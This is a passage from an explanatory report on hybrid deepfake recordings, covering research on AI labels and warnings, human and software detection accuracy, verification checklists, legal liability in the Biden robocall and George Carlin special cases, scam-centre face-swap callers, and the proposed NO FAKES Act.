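They uploaded their files, then downloaded the copies they could get back. The platforms had removed most of the marks, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files from their own companies. This supports using an invisible watermark as well as metadata. It also supports putting the label in the picture, so that people can see it without the platform having to read or display anything.

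### Do labels change what people believe?

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image, and some of the posts had a label underneath. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23, though the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post.

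These experiments don't show that producers should always write "manipulated", because every image in them supported a misleading claim, so less belief was a better result. A label that made viewers doubt the true testimony of the activists in the HBO documentary would do harm. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the accompanying posts even when the claims were true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect among more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU.

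Labels can also affect how people see the performer's contribution. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think humans had contributed less to an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels didn't change whether people thought the image was true, which conflicts with the results above. If the same happens with video, a bare "AI" label on the Tom Cruise golf clip would lead viewers to underestimate Miles Fisher's contribution. "AI MODIFIED: FACE" should do better, but none of these experiments tested wording that names the altered part.

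A label on one post may also change how people judge the posts around it. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six, and a third group saw no labels. The labels reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. But people who saw labels on some posts believed the unlabelled ones slightly more, by 0.057 standard deviations.

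Most of that increase seems to have gone to the genuine photographs, which would be good, but the study was too small to settle this. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of such an effect, while *The Unintended Consequences* found that it did occur. A fake that a platform fails to label therefore probably gains credibility from the labels on other posts. The effect on any one viewer is small, but platforms miss many fakes.

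### When people know a video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because two of its three experiments used a hybrid recording. The researchers filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits to taking a bribe while someone secretly records him in a bar. They then used DeepFaceLab, the program behind the Cruise clips, to replace the actor's face with another actor's. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

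Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the first experiment, with 175 participants, those who saw the warning and the deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake, 28 still judged Carter guilty because of what was in it.

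The second experiment, with 275 people, compared different warnings.

| Warning | Guilt rating, face-swapped video | Guilt rating, genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's rating was −0.29, so even the specific warning removed only part of the video's influence. The general warning made people no more likely to think the video was fake, but it still lowered their ratings, including for the genuine video. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason. Wrongly calling the genuine video a deepfake also helped Carter, so a politician who dismisses an embarrassing recording as AI may benefit even if the recording is real.

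These figures may overstate how persistent the belief is. Carter is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about him, so some may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. People who know a real politician's record have other evidence to consider.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends to real people. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a 2021 study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The study used fakes of real politicians, voiced by actors. In the American one, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the Capitol. Most viewers were suspicious, but they still thought less of the politicians. A fact-check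 made people less likely to believe the video but didn't repair the politician's reputation, though most of the damage had faded within a week.

A full explanation may work better than a label. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade political deepfakes gave some people false memories of invented scandals, but no more consistently than plain text did. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception.

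The type of material limits what each study can show about hybrid recordings.

| Experiment | Material | Did a human performance drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | AI-made still images | No |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI-made or AI-altered still images | No |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, first two experiments | Face swap over an actor's confession | Yes |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, third experiment | Generated video of a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat | No |
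| Hameleers and colleagues | Altered footage of politicians with voice actors | Yes |
| Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* | AI avatar of a witness who accuses a politician of a hit-and-run | No |

Warnings worked only partly on both face-swapped and fully generated videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 47 per cent of those who saw the warning still believed the face-swapped video. In the third, 56 per cent still believed the influencer's generated confession. Spearing and colleagues also found, in a study of 1,250 participants, that a warning reduced the avatar's influence without removing it. So the limits of warnings don't seem to depend on whether a person performed. The evidence on wording is weaker for hybrid recordings because it comes from still images, and none of these experiments tested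 a converted voice.

A producer therefore shouldn't rely on a label to prevent harm from a recording that would badly hurt someone if people believed it, such as a false confession. A satirist should make the joke obvious in the performance as well as in the caption.

### Recordings that arrive without a disclosure

People are not very good at detecting fakes, and the newest ones are harder to spot. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 282 of 390 deepfake videos (72 per cent) and wrongly flagged 82 of 390 genuine ones (21 per cent). They were just as confident about the fakes as about the genuine videos, so a viewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a video is genuine.

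*DF26* (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on a new collection of AI-generated and AI-manipulated videos. They recognised only 52.6 per cent of the fakes, barely better than guessing, and wrongly doubted 24 per cent of the real videos. On two earlier collections, they had recognised 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes. These figures combine face swaps with other kinds of fake, so the rate for face swaps alone could be higher or lower.

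In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged genuine recordings and fakes from 138 sources. Typical accuracy was about 67 per cent, and self-described IT experts reached 72 per cent. Participants did worse on genuine speech than on most types of fake, a sign that many people now doubt real voices. The study groups the fakes by type of text-to-speech system, so it provides little evidence about voice conversion, where the timing and hesitations come from a person.

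People spot a fabricated political speech more easily when a voice actor supplies the sound than when good text-to-speech software does. Voice conversion should remove much of the clue in the actor's voice, because it replaces the actor's timbre. The speaker's accent may matter too. In the study by Spearing and colleagues, British participants were less likely to think the avatar was a deepfake when it had an Indian accent, possibly because they were less able to notice flaws in an accent they heard less often.

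Software cannot yet reliably replace human judgement. In August 2026, just after the EU began to require AI providers to offer detection tools, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and evaded all but one of those detectors. General chatbots are a particularly bad choice. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT failed to spot 92 per cent of fake videos made with Sora, even though the same company made both.

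YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove labels that this system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals, which suggests that the company expects the system to make some mistakes. If a platform labels a performer's genuine work as AI, the performer needs a way to appeal, but *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Pinterest and Vimeo had one.

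Anyone buying a detector should ask for separate error rates for face swaps, converted voices and partly altered audio. A good average score across all fakes may come mostly from the detector's results on text-to-speech clones and fully generated video.

### Why a real performance can mislead a check

Checks for wholly synthetic material rely on signs that no real person was recorded, such as odd body movement, wrong lighting or speech without breaths. These signs may be missing from a hybrid recording because the performer's body casts real shadows and a converted voice can keep the performer's pauses.

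The altered part may also be small, as in C2PA's face-replacement example. Software that gives the whole frame one average score then mostly measures genuine footage. Likewise, if someone replaces 12 seconds of a ten-minute audio interview, 98 per cent of the recording is still real.

Checking each 12-second segment separately helps to find the altered one, but it creates more false alarms. A ten-minute interview has 50 segments. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine segments and its errors are independent, a wholly genuine interview has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. An investigator should treat one flagged segment as a reason to listen again, not as proof of alteration.

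Asking a caller to turn their head or touch their face has a similar weakness. It can expose a video prepared earlier by showing whether a person is responding, but it doesn't identify that person. A performer using a live face swap can comply, and the swap on 404 Media's Teams call held up under such gestures.

Conversely, people who discover that AI made a face may wrongly conclude that the whole event is invented, although the person behind the face may be a real witness. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it especially hard to decide what counts as a deepfake when only part of a video was artificial, and they came across deepfake segments hidden in longer compilations.

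It is better to examine the face, voice, words and setting separately. The original performance is the best evidence, so an investigator should search for the clothes, room and movements as well as the face. Footage of the same movements in the same room with a different face would show that someone had altered one of the two recordings.

### How many flagged recordings are genuine?

Even a fairly good check produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 videos, of which 110 are deepfakes and the rest are genuine. That 11 per cent is the share Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their 400 posts. The people in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* caught 72 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of genuine videos. If the publisher's staff did as well, they would catch about 79 fakes and wrongly flag about 187 genuine videos.

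- They correctly flag 72 per cent of 110 fakes, which is about 79.
- They wrongly flag 21 per cent of 890 genuine videos, which is about 187.
- They flag 266 videos in total, and 187 of these, or 70 per cent, are genuine.

They also miss 31 fakes. With the error rates from *DF26*, they would flag about 272 videos, 79 per cent of them genuine, and miss 52 fakes.

The share of fakes among the incoming videos makes a large difference, even if the staff are equally skilled in every case.

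| Fakes among 1,000 videos | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flagged videos that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 360 | 105 | 23 per cent |
| 110 | 79 | 187 | 70 per cent |
| 10 | 7 | 208 | 97 per cent |

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of real and fake videos, as in the first row, which makes a flag look far more reliable than it would be in a newsroom. If 11 per cent of videos are fake and staff catch 72 per cent of them, they can wrongly flag only about 9 per cent of genuine videos before most of their flags are wrong. A publisher can make flags more reliable by checking only videos that already look doubtful for another reason, such as an anonymous source or an implausible statement, because a larger share of those will be fake.

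### A short checklist

For a publisher releasing a hybrid recording:

1. Put the label in the picture or the sound, and don't rely on the platform to add one.
2. Upload a trial copy to each platform. A day later, look at it on a phone and a computer from an account that didn't post it.
3. Download that copy and check whether the Content Credentials and watermark are still there.
4. Play the recording once to a few people who know nothing about it. Ask who was speaking, what AI changed and whether the event happened.
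5. If they get the answers wrong, change the wording or the recording and try again with different people.

For an investigator with an unlabelled recording:

1. Don't treat a missing label as evidence that the recording is genuine.
2. Ask the sender for the original file. Even the way someone saves a clip can matter, since The Decoder found that right-clicking on a Sora video to save it lost the credentials.
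3. Check the face, voice, words and setting separately, and search for the original performance.
4. Estimate how common fakes are among similar recordings before deciding how much weight to give a detector's result.
5. Contact the person who appears in the recording and, if possible, the person who posted it.
6. Get independent evidence before calling a recording fake, because a false accusation can discredit a genuine one.

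## Holding performers, writers and producers liable

When a hybrid recording harms somebody, the list of who contributed what also shows who might be liable. Laws differ in how much weight they give to what a person knew, whether they chose the identity, whether they controlled publication and what they gained, so a person can be liable under one law and not under another.

| Law | What a claimant or prosecutor usually has to show | Facts that matter most |
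|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A false statement about something important, by someone who knew it was false and meant to deceive; to win damages, also that the victim relied on it | Knowledge |
| US telephone law | A call in an artificial voice without consent, or a false caller ID meant to defraud or harm | Control of the calls |
| Election law | In New Hampshire, for example, a campaign call that knowingly misrepresents where it comes from | Knowledge and control |
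| Defamation | A false statement, published to others, that damages a living person's reputation | Control of publication |
| Right of publicity | Use of someone's identity without consent, usually for commercial purposes | Choice of identity, and gain |

A fake confession can defame the person imitated, because it falsely shows them confessing. In the United States, a public figure also has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. Heirs generally can't sue over damage to a dead person's reputation, so they rely on publicity rights and copyright.

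Whether a performer profited is the weakest evidence of guilt, since people can commit fraud at a loss and most performers are paid for their work. A very high fee for easy work is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the performer knew something was wrong.

### The Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". The voice was a text-to-speech clone, so there was no performer. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, used ElevenLabs' software to turn it into speech.

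The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how much Kramer decided. He put "malarkey" in the script because it was Biden's catchphrase. He chose Kathy Sullivan's mobile number as the caller ID. Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, was helping to run a campaign for Biden. Kramer sent the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a start time to Voice Broadcasting, a calling company. With his permission, the company added a line telling people to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. It placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, which had the same owners.

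| | Knew the call would deceive | Chose Biden's voice | Controlled the calls | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attention for his cause, by his account |
| Carpenter | He says not | No | No | $150 |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Disputed | No | Yes, on Kramer's instructions | Business from Kramer |
| Lingo Telecom, the phone carrier | No sign of it | No | Could have refused them | Business from Life |

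The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because his conduct was deliberate and egregious. The fine was for the false caller ID, and the cloned voice was evidence that he meant to deceive. The FCC didn't have to show that anyone had believed the call. If Kramer had used his own number, this fine would have had no legal basis, even with the cloned voice.

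A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. He admitted organising the calls but told jurors he wanted to warn the country about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply, because the primary was only a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. The verdict doesn't show which argument, if either, persuaded the jurors.

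The civil case went against Kramer. The League of Women Voters and three people who received the call sued in March 2024, and Kramer never responded, so the court treated their allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that an acquittal doesn't block civil claims under different laws with a lower standard of proof. The three voters all recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the laws on artificial-voice calls and campaign calls set fixed damages that don't depend on whether the trick worked. Each voter was entitled to $500 under telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, and the court tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

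The judge made the order on 21 November 2025 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. The judgment is a weak precedent because Kramer didn't turn up and nobody argued his side, though Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the League calling it a "critical precedent". The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act the League relied on. Kramer has said he will pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

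Carpenter told the Associated Press, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." He said he had thought that Kramer worked for Biden's campaign and that a clone would save the candidate a trip to the studio (*Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall*, 2024). Kramer agreed that Carpenter didn't know how he would use the recording. The FCC's fine was against Kramer alone, and the League's lawsuit didn't name Carpenter.

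That seems fair if his account is true, though he had reasons to ask questions. The script urged Biden's own supporters not to vote on Tuesday, and a president's campaign doesn't usually pay a street magician $150 through Venmo. But Biden wasn't on the New Hampshire ballot, so the message was less strange than it now looks. When the story broke, Kramer told him to delete their emails. Carpenter instead kept his messages and took the story to NBC News, which revealed Kramer's role to the public. If he had deleted them, he would have helped hide a deception he by then knew about.

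Lingo Telecom settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. American carriers rate each call by how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo gave 3,978 of these calls the top rating. It relied on a certificate from Life Corporation, earlier research on the company and 16 years of doing business with it, but never checked the number itself. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that nothing in the settlement suggests Lingo knew what the calls said. Lingo paid for vouching for a number it hadn't checked, so it would have owed the same if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

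Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that they hadn't "initiated" the calls. In March 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case against them, because companies that didn't place the calls could still be liable, depending on their knowledge and involvement (National Law Review's *NEW HAMPSHIRE DEEPFAKE SCANDAL TCPA LAWSUIT* (2025)). Both companies then settled. The extra line with Sullivan's number weakened their defense, since a company that helps write a message can't easily claim it only transmitted it.

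### The George Carlin special

Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen host *Dudesy*, a comedy podcast whose premise is that an AI of the same name runs the show. On 9 January 2024 they released an hour of new stand-up in the voice of George Carlin, who died in 2008. The "AI" opened by explaining that it had listened to all of Carlin's material and was doing an impression, so viewers knew they weren't hearing Carlin. Nobody had asked his estate for permission.

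The estate sued on 25 January for violation of publicity rights and copyright infringement. A spokesperson for the hosts then said that Kultgen had written the special (Smithsonian Magazine), and a representative called Dudesy "a fictional podcast character created by two human beings" (quoted in Akin Gump's *A "George Carlin" Special Sparks Controversy*). The hosts took the video down within a week and settled on 1 April, agreeing never to repost it or use Carlin's image, voice or likeness without the estate's written approval (The Indiana Lawyer). In their *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2024), Main Sequence and Dudesy acknowledge that the special brought the podcast traffic and extra revenue, but they mention no payment to the estate.

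The false description hurt the hosts in court. The Estate of George Carlin's *Complaint for Damages* (2024) treated the AI's introduction as an admission that they had copied five decades of routines into a machine. If Kultgen wrote the jokes himself after listening to Carlin, much of that claim fails, because copyright doesn't protect a comedian's style. Whoever made the voice presumably still needed recordings of Carlin.

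The publicity claim hardly changes when a human gives part of the performance. ABA Journal's *George Carlin's estate sues over AI comedy special* quotes the complaint's argument that the result is the same whether AI made the whole special or only helped a human imitate Carlin. Either way, the hosts chose his identity, published the video and earned money from it. Their best defense might have been that California's law on dead celebrities then dealt mainly with merchandise and advertising and exempted many entertainment works. Since January 2025, California's AB 1836 has required the heirs' consent for a digital replica in a film, video or sound recording, with exceptions that include satire and parody.

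Kultgen should have asked the estate for permission, with or without AI. His duty to the audience is less clear. The video was free and openly an imitation, so a viewer who believed that software wrote the jokes would struggle to show a loss, and a fraud claim would probably fail. An invented AI host can also be a legitimate comic character, as long as the audience knows the host is invented.

Here much of the audience wasn't in on the pretence, and it let the writer avoid answering for his own material. On the podcast, Kultgen said of the special, "I don't know what's in it." A writer in that position should at least drop the character as soon as someone affected by the work objects. Carlin's daughter, Kelly, had criticised the special publicly by 11 January, but the hosts' side named the writer only after the lawsuit.

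### Face models in scam centres

Scam gangs in Southeast Asia advertise for people, known as "AI models", to take face-swapped video calls. Some roles involve around a hundred live calls a day, according to WIRED's findings from March 2026, summarised in Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026). A chat operator first spends weeks posing as a romantic partner or investor. When the target asks for a video call, the model takes it, with their face swapped to match the persona's photographs.

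Unlike a film double, the model lies directly to the victim. Someone might take the first call without understanding the job, but is unlikely to still misunderstand it by the hundredth. One applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel, said she spoke four languages and had a year's experience, and asked for $7,000 a month. Her experience is evidence that she knew what the work involved, and her asking price suggests she could choose whether to do it.

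Models may also move from one gang to another. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a fraud analyst who recognised a woman in a Telegram recruitment channel from an attempt to defraud his mother two months earlier. That scam had presumably used her own face, since he could recognise her. An advertisement like hers suggests a willing worker, but a gang could post one on behalf of somebody it controls.

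Many chat operators are trafficking victims who work long shifts under threat of violence, and some of the people on camera may be too. A trafficked worker can know as much about the fraud as Angel, so the difference between them is whether they could refuse. The Council of Europe's trafficking convention requires member countries to make it possible not to punish victims for crimes they were compelled to commit. Britain's Modern Slavery Act gives adults a defence to many offences if exploitation compelled them to act and a reasonable person in their situation would have had no realistic alternative.

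The two groups also overlap. Some employers take workers' passports, so a person who answered an advertisement willingly may be unable to leave a month later. It seems right to hold that person responsible for the calls they made while they could still leave, but not for the later ones. Messages with the recruiter, pay records and travel documents can help show when the worker lost the freedom to leave. A worker who goes on to recruit others, or takes a share of the proceeds, has a much weaker claim to have been held captive.

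Raids on the compounds have led to arrests, but an arrest alone is weak evidence of guilt because the police may find willing recruits and captives in the same building. Prosecutors should establish who was free to leave before charging anyone for appearing on camera. The people who set the quotas, hold the passports and collect the money do not have the excuse of captivity.

### When "I only acted" is a good defence

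A performer who doesn't know about the deception, and has no good reason to suspect it, should not be liable. That covers an actress whose old film someone alters to show another woman's face, and a double who believes the star has signed a licence. It should also cover an actor who plays a politician in what looks like an ordinary satirical sketch, if the producer later cuts the jokes and releases it as news.

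The performer's defence weakens as the warning signs increase. An actor hired to stand at a replica of a president's podium and announce a surrender should ask where the video will appear and how the producer will label it. A written answer protects the actor if the producer lied. Someone who suspects the truth and avoids asking deserves little sympathy, and courts in many places treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. A performer who understands the scam and willingly takes part in a live call to a victim has no defence.

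A performer who discovers the deception after publication can still stop promoting the recording, object in writing and correct false statements about who performed.

### When "I only wrote it" is a good defence

Whether a writer should be liable depends on what they knew about the face or voice that would deliver the words. Suppose a scriptwriter invents a confession for a fictional mayor, and the producer later gives the character a real mayor's face. The producer has turned fiction into a false statement about a real person, and the writer shouldn't be liable for it. A writer who knew whose face would be used, and that viewers would believe the performance was real, helped create the lie and should share the blame even if they never used the software.

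Neither Kramer nor Kultgen could use this defence. Kramer wrote the script, commissioned the voice and ordered the calls, and Kultgen helped to publish what he himself had written.

### "The software made the voice"

This defence should almost always fail, because someone still asked for the voice and decided to use it. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that the existing limits on calls with an artificial voice cover AI-made voices. In David Greene's case against Google, Judge Breyer read the *Midler* decision as covering imitation by a machine.

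It has some force when the likeness was accidental, but only until the user learns of it.

### Parody

Parody is a defence to some of these claims but not others. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude mock advertisement about the preacher Jerry Falwell, partly because readers could not reasonably take it as fact. That reasoning works well as a defence to defamation claims, but it doesn't help against fraud claims, which depend on the victim believing the lie, or against the rules on robocalls, which apply whether or not the message is a parody. Kramer could hardly have called his message a parody, since nothing in it told voters it was a joke.

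The defense against a publicity claim usually depends on how much the work adds to the person's likeness. State publicity laws typically make exceptions for artistic expression, according to the law firm Finnegan. In a 2001 case over T-shirts of the Three Stooges, California's Supreme Court asked whether a celebrity's likeness was raw material for something new or the whole substance of the work. A sketch that puts a minister's face on a comedian to mock the minister's own policy should pass this test easily, because the joke wouldn't work without that face.

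A parody can harm the person it depicts even when viewers recognise it as a joke. Many people in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments still judged a man guilty after accepting that his filmed confession was fake. A parodist who invents a believable crime for a real person should therefore have a weaker defence than one who exaggerates something the person really said or did, even if both videos have the same label.

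The Carlin special is a borderline case. The estate argued that it neither satirised Carlin nor offered an independent critique of society. The first point looks right, but the second is harder to accept because the routine included jokes about mass shootings and billionaires. Still, the hosts could have told the same jokes in their own voices. They used Carlin's because people wanted more Carlin, and an hour-long imitation under his name was more a substitute for his work than a comment on it. On that reasoning the estate had the stronger argument, but the case settled, so no court had to decide.

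## Dividing liability with tool providers and platforms

A victim who can sue only the people who made a hybrid recording may recover nothing. The producer may be anonymous or broke, and performers rarely have much money. The company that supplied the software and the platform that carried the clip are easier to find and better able to pay, but they usually knew the least about the recording. In the United States, their liability depends on a mix of state laws, narrow federal laws and old copyright rules. The main attempt to replace much of this with one federal rule is a bill that stalled in the Senate in September 2026.

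### The NO FAKES bill

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would give each person a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the current version as the bill's fourth appearance since a 2023 draft. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced it on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Blackburn's office. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz did. No later vote appears to have taken place by early December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have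 to reintroduce it.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended in committee, defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or likeness. The person either "did not actually perform or appear" in the recording, or did, but their performance has been altered so much that its fundamental character has changed.

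The Tom Cruise golf clip would meet this definition because Cruise wasn't there, even though Miles Fisher was. The definition would not protect Fisher, since nobody could readily identify him behind Cruise's face. It also excludes imitation without software, so the bill would not have helped Bette Midler against Ford and would not cover Kaitlin Aragon's version of "I Run", however much she sounds like Jorja Smith.

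A living person could license the right but not sell it, and a licence could last no more than ten years. It would need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person's own signature. The version introduced in May also accepted a representative's signature, but the committee removed that option for living adults. That would protect people from careless managers, though the bill has no provision for somebody too ill to sign. A child's licence could last five years at most, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval. Licences under a union agreement that deals with replicas would be exempt from these limits. A recording made under a licence could stay in circulation after the licence ends.

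After a person's death, the right would last ten years. Heirs could renew it every five years, up to 70 years in total, if they kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly. Keeping an old record or film on sale would count, so the estates of most famous performers should qualify easily. Creditors couldn't seize a living person's right in a bankruptcy, but the bill has no similar rule for a company that fails while holding other people's voice models, as Lovo did.

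### Whom the bill would make liable

Under the bill, the wrong is making an unauthorised replica available to the public, not creating it.

| Party | When it would be liable | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| A person who publishes the replica | They know it is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out | $5,000 per work |
| A company that publishes it | The same | $25,000 per work |
| A platform for user uploads | It receives a valid notice or court order and doesn't act | $25,000 per work if it has tried in good faith to follow the rules; otherwise $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
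| A company that supplies the tool | It knows the tool is mainly for unauthorised replicas of specific people | Usually $25,000 per product |
| A performer or writer who doesn't publish | Not liable under the bill | None |

A victim could claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits if the total exceeded the minimum, and a court could add punitive damages for wilful violations. A record company with an exclusive contract could also sue, so a label like FAMM would not need Smith to bring the case.

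The bill's rule on tools is narrow. It covers a product if its main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller promotes it for that purpose. A website that offers a ready-made Jorja Smith voice without her permission would be an obvious target. The bill expressly protects companies that supply any other tool from direct or secondary liability for what users publish with it. DeepFaceLab, the program behind the Cruise clips, would be protected because it works on any face. Haotian AI, the face swapper that scam call centres reportedly use, might be protected for the same reason, which seems too generous to a company that knows who its customers are. The protection helps explain why OpenAI endorses the bill.

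The committee added a defence for a "purely coincidental" resemblance, but it would apply only if the person imitated isn't publicly known or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. Haven could not have used this defence for "I Run" because Smith is famous. Its better argument would have been that it didn't know the vocal was a replica of her, but its use of her name in a hashtag would have weakened that argument. Someone who isn't an online service and removes the recording as soon as they learn the truth would owe nothing. That should protect a small label or an actor who reposts a clip in good faith, but not a producer who knew from the beginning.

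A platform would have to remove a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible after a valid notice. It would also have to use a digital fingerprint of the file to find and remove identical copies uploaded later. It would otherwise have no general duty to look for replicas. The claimant could ask a court clerk for a subpoena that forces the platform to identify the uploader, which matters when the account is anonymous, like the one that posted narration in what sounded like Kenjiro Tsuda's voice.

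The bill excludes news, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, along with documentary and biographical portrayals that don't create a false impression that the person took part. None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit material. The biographical exclusion also doesn't cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film, unless the First Amendment protects it. For the invented film in which Lena Ortiz sings and software gives her the voice of the late Marian Vale, the production company would therefore need permission from Vale's family for the songs, though perhaps not for a brief spoken scene.

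An AI label would be no defence. A producer who followed every European labelling rule could still owe damages to the person imitated.

### The free-speech objections

Cruz argued that the bill wasn't ready. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about how the bill would affect AI-made images of the kind President Trump shares online and satire from sites such as The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill doesn't threaten free speech and targets scams that would be plainly illegal offline. Coons pointed to the hearings and committee work behind the bill and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

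Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, although Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) notes that he and fellow Republicans Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns there too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill outright. Trendacosta's *Tell Congress* (2026) calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

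The exclusion for satire should protect The Onion in court, so the sponsors have the better case on that point. The objection is stronger about what happens before a dispute reaches court. Suppose a government minister objects to an invented sketch in which Sam Holt wears the minister's face and apologises to a pothole. The minister can send the platform an electronically signed notice. The platform avoids liability by removing the sketch and risks liability by leaving it up, so it will probably remove it.

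Holt can send a counter-notice, which the sponsors present as a protection for free speech, but he has to sign it by hand in front of a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury and agree that a federal court may hear a case against him. The platform must then wait at least 14 days, a long time before an election, and even then it doesn't have to restore the sketch. An anonymous satirist would also have to reveal their identity to the person they mocked.

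The fingerprint rule has a similar problem. A fact-checker who reposts the same file to explain that it is fake would have a good legal defence, but the software would find a match and remove the post anyway.

The minister, like anyone who sends a notice, would owe at least $25,000 per notice for knowingly misrepresenting a replica as unlawful or failing to consider the exclusions in good faith. That should discourage some bad claims, but Holt would have to sue to collect the money. Letting him answer with an electronic signature, and letting the platform restore political satire sooner, would reduce the imbalance without weakening the right much.

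### What American law already requires

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), in force since 1 July 2024, protects a person's voice whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. Anyone who publishes the voice knowing that they lack permission can be liable, and so can anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. The sponsors of the federal NO FAKES bill seem to have built on the same idea. But a "simulation" could include a human sound-alike, so Tennessee's law may reach some imitations that the federal bill would not. Tennessee's law also has no system of notices and removals, which leaves platforms with less guidance.

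The NO FAKES bill would stop states from making many new laws on replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve claims under laws that existed on 2 January 2025. These include the ELVIS Act and California's AB 1836, which covers replicas of dead performers and took effect one day before that date.

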